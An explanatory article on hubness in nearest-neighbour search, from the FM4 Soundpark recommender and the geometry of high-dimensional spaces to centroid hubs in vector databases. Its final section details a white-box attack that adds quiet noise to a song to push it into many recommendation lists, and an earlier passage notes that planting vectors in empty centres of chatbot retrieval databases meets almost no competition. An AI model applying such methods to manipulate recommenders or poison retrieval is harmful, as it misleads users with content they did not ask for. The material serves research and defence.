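# Hubness as a Security Weakness in Music Recommenders and Similarity Search

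## How nearest-neighbour recommendation works, and how hubs are counted

Hubness is a phenomenon of high-dimensional data in which a few items, the hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many items, the anti-hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of none. It matters in any system that answers requests by nearest-neighbour search. Music recommenders often work this way, as do image and sound search engines and the vector databases from which chatbots fetch documents. The system stores every item as a list of numbers, measures each item's distance from the request, and returns the closest few. Hubs therefore appear in the results for many requests they have little in common with, and anti-hubs never appear.

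Hubs arise naturally from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On a service that accepts items from outsiders, someone can also make a hub deliberately, so that the service shows a song, picture or document to people who asked for nothing like it. Researchers have studied both natural and artificial hubs on FM4 Soundpark, a small Austrian music recommender that is simple enough to follow from the sound file to the finished list.

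### The Soundpark recommender, step by step

In 2001 the Austrian public radio station FM4 opened the Soundpark, a website where musicians upload their songs free of charge and anyone can listen to them. New songs appeared on the front page after a short editorial review, and older ones became hard to find. Gasser and Flexer (2009), in *FM4 Soundpark*, describe the recommender they built to help listeners find the older songs. The catalogue then held 9,577 tracks by 4,689 artists. The recommender relied on the audio itself because the artists supplied little descriptive information beyond one or two of six genre labels, and the community seemed too small for collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the habits of other listeners.

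The program mixes each song down to one channel, resamples it to 22,050 samples a second and keeps the central two minutes. It cuts these into 46-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 23 milliseconds, which makes a little over 5,000 frames per song.

For every frame it then computes 20 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the rough shape of the sound's spectrum. A Fourier transform gives the energy at each frequency. The program groups the frequencies on the mel scale, which separates low tones more finely than high ones, as human hearing does, and takes the logarithm of each group's energy. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the resulting curve as a sum of waves, ordered from broad to fine, and the program keeps the first 20. This drops most of the fine detail, which is related to pitch, and retains timbre, the quality that distinguishes a piano from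 a guitar on the same note.

A song is now a set of about 5,000 points in 20 dimensions. The program ignores their order and summarises them with one multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The Gaussian has a mean vector μ, which is the average frame, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coefficient varies and which coefficients vary together. Flexer and Stevens (2017), in *Mutual proximity graphs for improved reachability in music recommendation*, give the size of this summary as 210 numbers, 20 means and 190 covariances, but including the 20 variances on the diagonal of Σ brings the total to 230. The summary keeps almost nothing of the melody or lyrics, and nothing of the order of verse and chorus.

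To compare two songs the program needs a distance between two Gaussians, and it uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. For Gaussians *p* and *q* in *d* dimensions (here 20) it has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\tfrac12\Big[\log\frac{\det\Sigma_q}{\det\Sigma_p}+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_q^{-1}\Sigma_p)+(\mu_p-\mu_q)^{\top}\Sigma_q^{-1}(\mu_p-\mu_q)-d\Big]$$

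The value from *p* to *q* generally differs from the value from *q* to *p*, so the program takes the average of the two, the symmetrised divergence:

$$D(p,q)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}{2}$$

The logarithms cancel in the sum, and the remaining terms grow when the two songs' frames spread differently (the trace terms) and when their average frames lie far apart relative to that spread (the terms in μ). Two identical Gaussians have distance zero. If two songs have the same covariance matrix, *D* is half the squared distance between their means, measured in units of the spread. Flexer, Gasser and Schnitzer (2010), in *Limitations of interactive music recommendation based on audio content*, call MFCCs combined with Gaussian models the de facto standard of the time for audio similarity.

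When a visitor plays a song, the program computes its distance to every other song and recommends the five closest. Gasser and Flexer report that this took about 50 milliseconds for 9,500 songs on an ordinary PC. The web player showed the five songs as a text list and as a small graph. Clicking a neighbour in the graph made it the new centre and showed its own five neighbours.

This procedure does not learn from listeners. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022) note in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* that adding a song requires only its Gaussian and its distances to the songs already there. A new song's place in the recommendations therefore depends only on its audio, which the uploader controls.

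The recommender succeeded by the measure its builders cared about. After it launched on 6 May 2008, the median number of distinct tracks downloaded per day rose from 338 to 593, and the median age of the accessed tracks rose from 200 days to 476. The recommender went offline at the beginning of 2021, when Adobe retired Flash, the software its player ran on.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Newer systems replace the Gaussian with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network computes for each item so that similar items lie close together. In *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems*, Tamm and Aljanaki (2026) reviewed 45 papers on recommenders that use audio. They found that hand-made features such as MFCCs dominated the early years and that networks that take spectrograms as input became more prominent from 2013. The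 pretrained networks they tested produce vectors of 200 to 4,800 numbers per track. All but one of their recommendation models still produced the final list by nearest-neighbour search.

The usual measure of closeness between embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Systems often scale all vectors to length one before comparing them. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 − 2cos(*u*,*v*), so the most similar items are also the nearest, and everything about nearest neighbours applies to cosine similarity too. In the simplest set-up tested in *When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the system averages the vectors of the tracks a person has played, rescales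 the average to length one, and ranks the catalogue by cosine similarity to it.

Other methods predict what people play next better than that set-up does. In the same comparison, with vectors from the audio network Music2Vec and a catalogue of 4,996 songs, it placed the track a person actually played next among the top 50 in 2.8% of cases. SASRec, a model that readjusts the vectors to listening histories, reached 46.8%. It still scores each song by multiplying two vectors, one for the listener's recent history and one for the song. TIGER, which reached 31.4%, does not search for neighbours. It turns each audio vector into a short code and generates the code of the next song piece by piece. Much of current practice, though not all of it, therefore still uses the nearest-neighbour step. An uploader has the most control in a system that ranks by audio alone.

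### Counting hubs

The standard measure of hubness is the k-occurrence. Each song in a catalogue has a nearest-neighbour list, made up of the *k* songs closest to it. A song's k-occurrence, written O^k, is the number of other songs' lists that include it. On Soundpark, *k* is 5.

The average k-occurrence is always *k*. A catalogue of *n* songs has *n* lists of *k* places each, or *nk* places in total. Each place adds one to the k-occurrence of exactly one song, so the k-occurrences sum to *nk*, and dividing by *n* gives *k*.

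This holds for any data and any distance measure, so a song can gain a place only if another song loses one. Hoedt and colleagues count a song as a hub if its k-occurrence is at least 5*k*, which on Soundpark means 25 lists or more. The factor of five is a convention. Flexer and Stevens require more than 25 lists instead of at least 25, and Flexer and colleagues used ten and twenty times *k*. An anti-hub has a k-occurrence of zero, so a listener can reach it only by picking it directly, for example from an alphabetical index.

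A toy catalogue of six songs shows how one song can take many of the places in the recommendation lists. The songs are points on a flat map, with straight-line distance and *k* = 2.

| Song | Position | Two nearest songs (distance) | k-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | (0, 0) | A (4.0), B (5.0) | 5 |
| A | (0, 4) | H (4.0), E (5.8) | 2 |
| B | (5, 0) | H (5.0), C (5.4) | 2 |
| C | (3, −5) | B (5.4), H (5.8) | 2 |
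| D | (−3, −5) | H (5.8), C (6.0) | 0 |
| E | (−5, 1) | H (5.1), A (5.8) | 1 |

The k-occurrences add up to 12, which is six songs times two places, and their mean is 2. Song H lies in the middle and appears in every list but its own. Song D appears in none, although it is no recluse: its nearest neighbour, H, is about as far away as C's second neighbour is from C. D's trouble is that every other song has at least two neighbours closer than D. The distance between D and H is the same in both directions, yet H is on D's list and D is not on H's. (Six songs are too few for a hub in the formal sense, since no song can appear in more than five lists and the threshold would be ten.)

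### The discovery of hubs in music

Music researchers found hubs by accident while trying to improve a similarity measure. In *Improving Timbre Similarity*, Aucouturier and Pachet (2004) tuned a measure of the same family as Soundpark's, which modelled each song with MFCCs and a mixture of several Gaussians. They tested more than a hundred variants on 350 songs by 37 artists, and checked how many of each song's nearest neighbours came from the same hand-picked group of similar-sounding songs. Tuning raised the share from 48% to about 65%, but no higher.

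Aucouturier and Pachet then looked at the errors. One query was Jimi Hendrix's "I Don't Live Today". Most of the ten results were sensible, with more Hendrix, Gary Moore and the Clash, but Joni Mitchell's "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter", a calm acoustic folk song, came fifth. It appeared in the top ten for 57 of the 350 queries, against a mean of 10. Aucouturier and Pachet suggested that most of the remaining errors came from a small number of such songs, fewer than a tenth of the collection, and called them hubs. Under the later 5*k* rule, which would set the threshold at 50 lists here, the Mitchell song is the only hub among the 15 worst cases they report.

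They did not know whether the effect would survive in a larger collection. Their follow-up, Aucouturier and Pachet (2008), *A Scale-Free Distribution of False Positives*, describes hubs as songs "irrelevantly close to very many songs". "Scale-free" refers to a distribution in which ordinary songs are extremely common and very large hubs are extremely rare. According to Flexer and colleagues' summary of that work, the pattern held for several ways of modelling the sound, but which songs became hubs depended on the model. That counts against the idea that some songs simply resemble everything. A song is a hub relative to a representation and a distance measure, so changing a song's representation can turn it into a hub.

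### The natural state of the Soundpark catalogue

In a larger set of 5,000 songs from Soundpark, before any attack or correction, Hoedt and colleagues counted 202 hubs (4.0%). Another 1,663 songs, a third of the set, were anti-hubs, which the system never recommended. The largest hub had a k-occurrence of 393, compared with a mean of 5, so it appeared in the recommendation lists of nearly 8% of the songs.

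If each list were instead a random draw of five songs, about 34 of the 5,000 songs would appear on no list, and a song with 25 appearances would almost never occur. The actual hubs each appear 25 or more times, so together they hold at least 5,050 of the 25,000 places.

The proportions are nearly the same in a snapshot of 7,665 songs, the full collection of early 2008, in which Flexer and Stevens found 291 hubs, 2,661 anti-hubs and a largest hub that appeared on 419 lists. They also simulated 100,000 listening sessions, each starting at a random song and following the recommendations for 20 songs without repeats. One song came up in 50,186 of these sessions. A listener who clicks from neighbour to neighbour tends to end up in a core of songs that can all be reached from one another, and Flexer and colleagues found that this core held only 29% of the catalogue.

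Actual listening was also concentrated on a few songs. Over 134 days in 2009, the site logged 432,808 plays through its web player. Three songs made up about a fifth of these, with 47,547, 27,195 and 10,065 plays, while most songs had ten or fewer. Flexer and colleagues interpreted this as matching their computer experiments. But popularity is skewed on any music site, and they did not show that the three songs were hubs under the similarity measure. This evidence is therefore weaker than the counts from the lists, which measure hubness directly.

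Changing the similarity measure can shrink the hubs, but it can also make the matches worse. When Flexer and colleagues tried a measure based on rhythmic changes in loudness, the largest hub shrank from 419 lists to 63, and the share of songs that appeared on at least one list rose from 65% to 82%. However, agreement in genre between a song and its nearest neighbour fell from 48% to 38%. A blend of the two measures kept the quality of the original matches and still left the largest hub on 180 lists.

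### Adversarial hubs and the vocabulary of attacks

All the hubs so far are natural hubs, which arise from the data without anyone intending them. An adversarial hub is an item that an attacker has altered or constructed to make it a hub. In the toy catalogue, suppose the maker of song D changes its sound so that its point moves to (0, −1), right beside H. D is now among the two nearest songs to each of the other five, so its k-occurrence rises from 0 to 5, even though the maker has changed no other song and gained no listeners.

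The method for doing this to real audio comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system treats them differently, while people notice little or nothing. Researchers first described them for image classifiers, where tiny pixel changes made a system mislabel a picture. The change is called a perturbation. For a song, it is faint added noise that the attacker computes to shift the song's representation in a chosen direction. An attack on Soundpark used such noise to push songs towards existing hubs.

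How hard an attack is depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system. For Soundpark, that means knowing how it encodes songs, its distance measure and the Gaussians of the whole catalogue, which is enough to calculate exactly how a change in the waveform will change the k-occurrence. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the system's internals and might instead send queries and observe the results, for instance, or prepare the item on a different system and hope the effect carries over. Many real situations lie in between, as when a service uses a published embedding network but keeps its catalogue private.

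An adaptive attack is designed to get around a defence the attacker knows about. Hoedt and colleagues note that many defences are considered useful only until someone proposes an attack they fail to stop, so they tested their own defence, which rescales the distances between songs, against adaptive attacks. The attacker keeps altering a song until it is a hub under the rescaled distances, rather than stopping once it is a hub under the original ones.

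## Why high-dimensional spaces produce hubs

In the toy catalogue, song H appeared on every list because it lay in the middle of the map. If a flat map held thousands of songs, being in the middle would not give a song this advantage, because every song would have close neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, central songs keep the advantage even when the catalogue is large. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović worked out why in *Hubs in Space* (2010), and most later research on hubs starts from their account.

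### How hubness grows with dimension

Radovanović and colleagues measure the hubness of a whole data set by the skewness of its k-occurrences:

$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(O^k-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

Here μ is the mean k-occurrence, which equals *k*, and σ is the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and weights large deviations most heavily. Skewness is zero if the counts are symmetric around the mean, and positive if a few items have counts far above it. The toy catalogue has a skewness of 0.84.

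To isolate the effect of dimension, Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions, drawing each coordinate independently from either a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or a standard Gaussian. They found each point's five nearest neighbours by straight-line distance and correlated each point's k-occurrence with its distance from the mean of the data.

| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform | Skewness, Gaussian | Correlation with distance from the mean, uniform | The same, Gaussian |
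|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, the counts of how often each point appears in other points' nearest-neighbor lists look like those of random lists, and a point's position is almost unrelated to its count. By 20 dimensions, the points near the mean are the hubs.

### Why points near the centre win

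The squared distance of a standard Gaussian point from the centre is the sum of its *d* squared coordinates. It averages *d*, with a standard deviation of √(2*d*). In 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance is therefore 1,000 ± 45, and the distance is about 31.6 ± 0.7, so nearly all the points lie in a thin shell around the centre. Distances between pairs of points also become nearly equal relative to their size, which is called distance concentration.

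As dimensions are added, the spread of 0.7 shrinks relative to the radius of the shell but not in absolute terms. Some points therefore always lie a little nearer the centre than others, despite the concentration.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, use Pythagoras' theorem to show why this small difference counts. Two independent Gaussian vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the squared distance between points *x* and *y* is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. The exact formula has one more term:

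$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y$$

Suppose the system ranks candidates *x* for a query *y*. The term ‖*y*‖² is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The term −2*x*·*y* depends on how well the candidate's direction matches the query's. But ‖*x*‖² depends only on the candidate, so it favours the same central points for every query. In the Gaussian case, ‖*x*‖² accounts for a third of the variance in squared distance from a typical query.

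Radovanović and colleagues compared two points as the number of dimensions increased, one at the usual distance from the centre of the data and one two standard deviations nearer. The nearer point has a smaller average distance to the rest of the data in any number of dimensions. They proved that, beyond some dimension, this advantage keeps growing as dimensions are added. It approaches a limit of about one unit of distance. In three dimensions the advantage is useless, because a query's five nearest neighbours among 10,000 points are simply those in its immediate vicinity, whatever their average distance to the rest of the data. In 1,000 dimensions even the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as everything else, so a small advantage moves a point up many places in the ranking of neighbours.

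They did not derive the skewness from this theorem, leaving that to future work. They also drew support from a limit theorem that Newman and Rinott published in 1985. If the number of dimensions goes to infinity first and the number of points afterwards, a typical point is no other point's nearest neighbour, while the variance in how often each point is a nearest neighbour grows without bound. A few points then fill nearly all the nearest-neighbour places. If the limits are taken in the opposite order, the hubs disappear, at least in the settings mathematicians have studied. Hubness therefore depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of points.

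### A worked example

Suppose we draw 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions and find each point's 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10). The squared distance between two points averages 2,000, and the squared distance from a point to the centre averages 1,000.

A point must be among the nearest 0.1% to enter a query's list. The squared distances from a typical query to the other points have a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of √6,000, or about 77.5. In a normal distribution, the lowest 0.1% of values lie at least 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, so the tenth neighbour is at a squared distance of about 2,000 − 3.09 × 77.5 ≈ 1,761.

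A point two standard deviations nearer the centre than usual has a squared distance from the centre of 1,000 − 2 × 44.7 ≈ 911. Its squared distance from a typical query averages 1,911 and varies only with the angle between the two, with a standard deviation of 2√911 ≈ 60.4. For the point to make the query's list, that squared distance must be 150 below its average, or about 2.5 standard deviations. The chance of that is roughly 0.65%, so over 10,000 queries the point appears on about 65 lists, compared with an average of 10.

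The normal approximation is somewhat rough this far from the mean, and allowing for the slight asymmetry of the distances raises the figure to about 90. A point at the usual distance from the centre has to beat its average by 239 to enter a list, so it enters only about one. Few points therefore appear in close to the average of 10 lists.

A point planted at the centre has a squared distance of about 1,000 from a typical query, far below the limit of 1,761 for entering that query's list. A query farther out than usual is farther from the centre but also from everything else, so the planted point enters all 10,000 lists.

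### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is roughly the number of independent directions in which its items vary, regardless of how many numbers the system stores for each item. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because an ant on the sheet can move in only two independent directions. One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count neighbours. Around a point where the intrinsic dimension is ℓ, doubling a small radius multiplies the number of items within it by about 2^ℓ.

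Hubness follows the intrinsic dimension more closely than the number of coordinates. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension. A biomedical set with 15,154 coordinates but an estimated intrinsic dimension of 9.6 had a skewness of 0.76. A set of radar measurements with 34 coordinates but an estimated intrinsic dimension of 13.6 had a skewness of 1.72.

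They then tested the idea by shuffling the values within every column of each data set, so that each feature kept its own distribution but lost its connection with the others. This raises the intrinsic dimension without changing the number of coordinates. In a set with 216 coordinates, skewness rose from 0.83 to 5.49, and it rose considerably in most of the other high-dimensional sets too. This experiment is better evidence than the correlations, which compare data sets that differ in many other ways.

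Compressing the vectors is therefore not an easy way to reduce hubness. Radovanović and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which represents data in fewer coordinates while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Skewness stayed roughly constant until only a small percentage of the coordinates remained, then dropped suddenly. By then the number of coordinates had reached the data's intrinsic dimension, and removing more risks discarding information that the search needs.

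### Density gradients and local centres

Data can have high intrinsic dimension and still produce no hubs. Salvy and colleagues compared 20,000 Gaussian points in 32 dimensions with 20,000 points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. The Gaussian points produced hubs near the centre, but the sphere produced none because no place on its surface is more central than another. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports the same contrast for Gaussian vectors before and after scaling to length one. In the highest dimension tested, scaling cut the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37 and the Robin Hood score, roughly the share of list places that would have to be reassigned to make all counts equal, from 0.61 to 0.12.

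These results count against a stronger claim in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), which finds that skewness rises with dimension and concludes that the effect is not tied to any specific distribution.

Salvy and colleagues favour density gradients as the explanation. An item's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where points are more tightly packed, so points in denser regions appear in many neighbour lists. In a Gaussian cloud density rises towards the centre, so the explanation agrees with that of Radovanović and colleagues. It also covers the sphere, where density is uniform, and predicts mild hubness in low dimensions. In a square filled evenly with points, those at the edge have neighbours only further in. This affects few points, since only 19% of the square's area lies within a twentieth of a side length of the edge. In a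 100-dimensional cube the corresponding share is 99.997%.

The density account is compatible with a remark by Radovanović and colleagues that hubs lie in sparsely populated regions, because the two statements use different measures. Density per unit of volume is highest at the centre of a Gaussian cloud, but in high dimensions the region around the centre has so little volume that hardly any points fall there.

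Ranking by cosine similarity amounts to placing all the vectors on a sphere. This would prevent hubs if the vectors were spread evenly over it, but real embeddings are spread unevenly, and Salvy and colleagues found that projecting them onto a sphere does not eliminate hubness. Deleting the hubs does not help either, because the next most central points become hubs.

Real data also tend to have several centres. The global average of a catalogue with clusters for metal, folk and hip-hop may resemble none of them. Radovanović and colleagues grouped each of their 50 data sets into clusters, and in most sets k-occurrence correlated more strongly with distance to the nearest cluster centre than with distance to the global mean. In the 216-coordinate set, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.11 respectively. The researchers chose the number of clusters that made the first correlation strongest, which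 biases the comparison somewhat, but it is hard to attribute so wide a gap to that choice alone.

### The empty centre and the centroid theorem

In the worked example, the most central of the 10,000 points would lie about 29 units from the centre, against the usual 31.6. It would be a strong natural hub, on roughly a thousand lists, but still far from the centre. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found the same gap around the centre in real text embeddings. They embedded documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering data set, and almost no vectors lay within a considerable radius of the centroid, the average of all the vectors. When they split the collection into clusters, each cluster also had an empty centre. An attacker who plants vectors in these empty regions faces almost no competition from stored ones.

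Their theorem gives a condition under which the centroid is closer to a stored vector than any other stored vector is. Suppose the database holds *n* vectors *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and let *c* be their centroid. Three numbers summarise Σ:

- *m*₁ = tr(Σ), the total variance over all directions
- *m*₂ = tr(Σ²), which is larger, for the same total, when a few directions carry most of the variance
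- *L*, the variance along the widest direction

Choose an acceptable probability of failure δ, and set *t*₁ = log(2/δ) and *t*₂ = log(2(*n* − 1)/δ), with natural logarithms. The condition is

$$2\big(m_1-2\sqrt{m_2t_2}\big)>\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\big(m_1+2\sqrt{m_2t_1}+2Lt_1\big)$$

If it holds, then for any given stored vector *x*ᵢ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\min_{j\ne i}\|x_i-x_j\|>\|x_i-c\|$$

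The proof relies on a standard bound on how far the squared length of a Gaussian vector is likely to stray from its average, and takes three steps:

1. The difference *x*ᵢ − *c* is Gaussian with covariance (1 − 1/*n*)Σ. The bound shows that its squared length exceeds the right-hand side of the condition with probability at most δ/2.
2. The difference between two stored vectors has covariance 2Σ, so its squared length averages twice the total variance. The bound limits the chance that a given pair is closer than the left-hand side allows. Adding up these chances over all *n* − 1 possible neighbours of *x*ᵢ again gives at most δ/2.
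3. With probability at least 1 − δ neither failure occurs. The condition puts the smallest likely distance to a neighbour above the largest likely distance to the centroid, so the centroid is closer.

The result follows from the factor of two on the left. That factor appears because the difference between two stored vectors contains the random variation of both, while averaging removes the variation from the centroid.

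In the isotropic case, where the vectors have variance 1 in every direction, *m*₁ and *m*₂ both equal the number of dimensions *d*, and *L* is 1. For 100,000 such vectors and δ = 0.01, *t*₁ is 5.30 and *t*₂ is 16.81.

| Dimensions | Left-hand side | Right-hand side | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2(1,000 − 259.3) ≈ 1,481 | 1,000 + 145.6 + 10.6 ≈ 1,156 | holds |
| 100 | 2(100 − 82.0) ≈ 36 | 100 + 46.0 + 10.6 ≈ 157 | fails |

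The condition begins to hold at about 460 dimensions. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the centroid may still be the nearest neighbour of most vectors where the condition fails. In simulations by Li and colleagues with vectors from a single Gaussian, the centroid was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions, but it usually was in 100 and always was in 1,000.

The condition depends on *n* only through a logarithm, so adding items is a weak remedy. With 1,000 isotropic dimensions, the condition would still hold for about 10¹⁷ vectors. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers their effective dimension, *m*₁²/*m*₂. In Li and colleagues' rough version of the condition, the effective dimension must be large compared with log(*n*/δ), and the ratio *m*₁/*L* must be large compared with log(1/δ). This version shows how the threshold scales but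 doesn't give its value. In the example, log(*n*/δ) is only 16, while the exact condition requires about 460 dimensions.

They also give a version for cosine similarity, in which the hub is the centroid scaled to length one. This argument is looser because it treats the similarities as approximately Gaussian. It requires the hub to be clearly more similar to a vector than another stored vector is on average. They measured this difference in similarity at 0.23 to 0.24 on HotpotQA with three embedding models.

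### What happens with real embeddings

Text embeddings are not Gaussian, so the theorem's conclusion may not hold for real databases. Li and colleagues embedded HotpotQA documents with three BGE models, which produce vectors of 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions. They varied the database from 100 to 100,000 vectors and counted how often a vector was closer to the centroid than to any other stored vector.

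With one centroid for the whole database, the share was high for small databases and fell as they grew. A larger collection is more likely to contain another document on the same subject, which lies closer than an average over all subjects. When the researchers divided the database into clusters of about 100 vectors and gave each its own centroid, the share stayed above 84% for straight-line distance and above 74% for cosine distance at every database size. The pattern was similar for queries that were not in the database. That result matters more for security than the one for stored documents, because an attacker wants to reach the people who search.

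Clustering helps partly because the vectors within a cluster come closer to forming a single cloud with one centre, as the theorem assumes. Each centroid also competes with fewer vectors. With 100 isotropic vectors instead of 100,000, the condition begins to hold at about 310 dimensions rather than 460. This modest change suggests that having a centre in the right subject area matters more than having fewer competing vectors. Clustering requires a separate centre for every hundred vectors, or about 1,000 for the largest database tested.

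In simulations with many Gaussian clusters of 100 points each, the share no longer fell as the database grew. It settled at 60% to 70%, depending on the dimension.

### Intrinsic dimension and adversarial vulnerability

Related theoretical work covers how far an attacker must move an item to change its rank. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved that the required movement shrinks towards zero as the intrinsic dimension around a query rises, provided the data set is large enough. The journal version, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2021), *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*, extends the analysis to moving a query away from a target as well as towards it, and to the query's rank among the target's neighbours.

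The size of the effect follows from the way neighbours are counted. If the number of items within distance *r* of a query grows as *r*^ℓ, then the distances of the neighbours ranked *a* and *b* have a ratio of about (*a*/*b*)^(1/ℓ). To lift an item from rank *b* to rank *a*, the attacker moves it straight towards the query by this fraction of its distance:

$$\delta\approx 1-\Big(\frac{a}{b}\Big)^{1/\ell}\approx\frac{\log(b/a)}{\ell}$$

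Here δ is a distance, not the failure probability above, and the last approximation holds for large ℓ. Lifting an item from rank 1,000 to rank 10 takes a move of about 60% of the distance when ℓ is 5, 37% when ℓ is 10, and 9% when ℓ is 50.

*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (Furon, 2020), by one of the co-authors, later showed that a move slightly beyond this threshold succeeds only with a certain probability, whereas the published theorem had stated that success was guaranteed. In the example, the probability at the threshold itself is a little under one half.

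Furon's refined formula closely matched measurements on six large data sets, four of them with a billion vectors each. Image features with 2,048 coordinates often had a local intrinsic dimension above 30, while for three of the billion-vector sets it was often below 5. The formula underestimated how far an intruding item had to move when a query had a few true matches among many unrelated items. The true matches lie much closer to the query than the rest, so the intruding item must move further to rank above them.

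These formulas describe an attack on one query, whereas an adversarial hub has to move up the results for thousands of queries at once. They also measure changes to the vector rather than to the image. Furon points out that there may be no image with exactly the vector the attacker wants, and that a small change in the vector may require a large change to the image.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* attributes imperceptible attacks on classifiers to the gap between the number of input coordinates and the intrinsic dimension of the data. Training does not constrain a network in directions along which the examples never vary, so an attacker can exploit those directions. The paper proves this effect for two-layer networks. By this account, a low intrinsic dimension can make the embedding network easier to fool, even though it makes the neighbour rankings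 harder to overturn.

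## Turning a song into a hub by altering its sound

*On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval* (Prinz, Flexer and Widmer, 2021) showed that an uploader could turn a song into a hub on Soundpark by adding faint noise to it. This was the first time such an attack had been demonstrated on a music recommender. Earlier attacks in music research had mostly altered a song's spectrogram, the record of its energy at each frequency over time. Many altered spectrograms don't correspond to any possible sound, so those attacks needed an extra step to produce valid audio. Prinz and colleagues avoided this step by computing the changes directly on the waveform.

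The researchers first compared four methods on an instrument classifier, a neural network that names the instrument in a short recording. The method they then used on the recommender adapts Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on speech recognition. It cut the classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 9.4%, while random noise of about the same loudness cut it only to 78.5%, so the damage came from the precise shape of the noise.

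### The attack step by step

The program first computes the divergence between the attacker's song and every existing hub, and picks the nearest hub as its target. A hub is close to many songs, so a song that moves towards it will usually come closer to many of the same songs. Prinz and colleagues also tried targeting a random hub and the largest hub, but neither worked significantly better.

The attack does not try to raise the k-occurrence directly because that number changes only in whole steps. Most tiny changes to the waveform leave it exactly as it was, which gives the program no hint about which way to go. The divergence to the hub changes smoothly, so the program minimises this quantity instead:

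$$L(\delta)=\|\delta\|_2^2+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_{x+\delta},G_t)$$

*x* is the original waveform, a list of numbers called samples, and δ is the perturbation, a list of the same length that the program adds to it. The first term, the sum of the squares of the added values, is the energy of the noise. In the second term, *G*ₓ₊δ is the Gaussian that summarises the altered song, *G*ₜ is the Gaussian of the target hub, and *D*_KL is the divergence between them. The weight α sets how much extra noise the attacker will accept for a given step towards the hub.

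Every stage of the recommender's calculation, from the waveform through the MFCCs to the divergence, is differentiable. The program can therefore work backwards through it and find, for each sample, whether raising that sample slightly would raise or lower *L*. These slopes together make up the gradient. The program starts with no noise at all and repeats the following update, using a standard optimisation routine called Adam:

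$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}L)\big)$$

The step size η determines how far each sample moves in the direction that lowers *L*. Clipping keeps every added value between −ε and ε. In the code for their later repeat of the attack, Hoedt and colleagues set α to 25, η to 0.001 and ε to 0.1. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.1 is a loose limit, and the energy term is the main thing keeping the noise quiet.

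Every ten steps, the program compares the altered song with the rest of the catalogue and counts the lists the song would now appear on. If the count is above the hub threshold, the attack has succeeded and the program stops. If the song has not passed the threshold after 500 steps, the program stops and the attack has failed.

The recommender analyses about 2.6 million samples from each song and summarises them as a Gaussian with only 230 numbers. Many different perturbations would shift those numbers in the same way, so the attacker's program can look for a quiet one.

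### What noise at 39 decibels sounds like

Prinz and colleagues measured the loudness of the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the original music with the energy of the perturbation, in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The songs successfully turned into hubs had an average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 39.1 dB, which means the music had about 8,000 times the energy of the noise and 90 times its amplitude.

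At around 40 dB, the noise in their listening examples is often inaudible, or audible only as a faint high-frequency sound in quieter passages. In their tests on the instrument classifier, the noise was noticeable at 16 dB. The instruments were still recognisable at −8 dB, where the noise has more energy than the music, but at −25 dB the recordings were too distorted to be meaningful.

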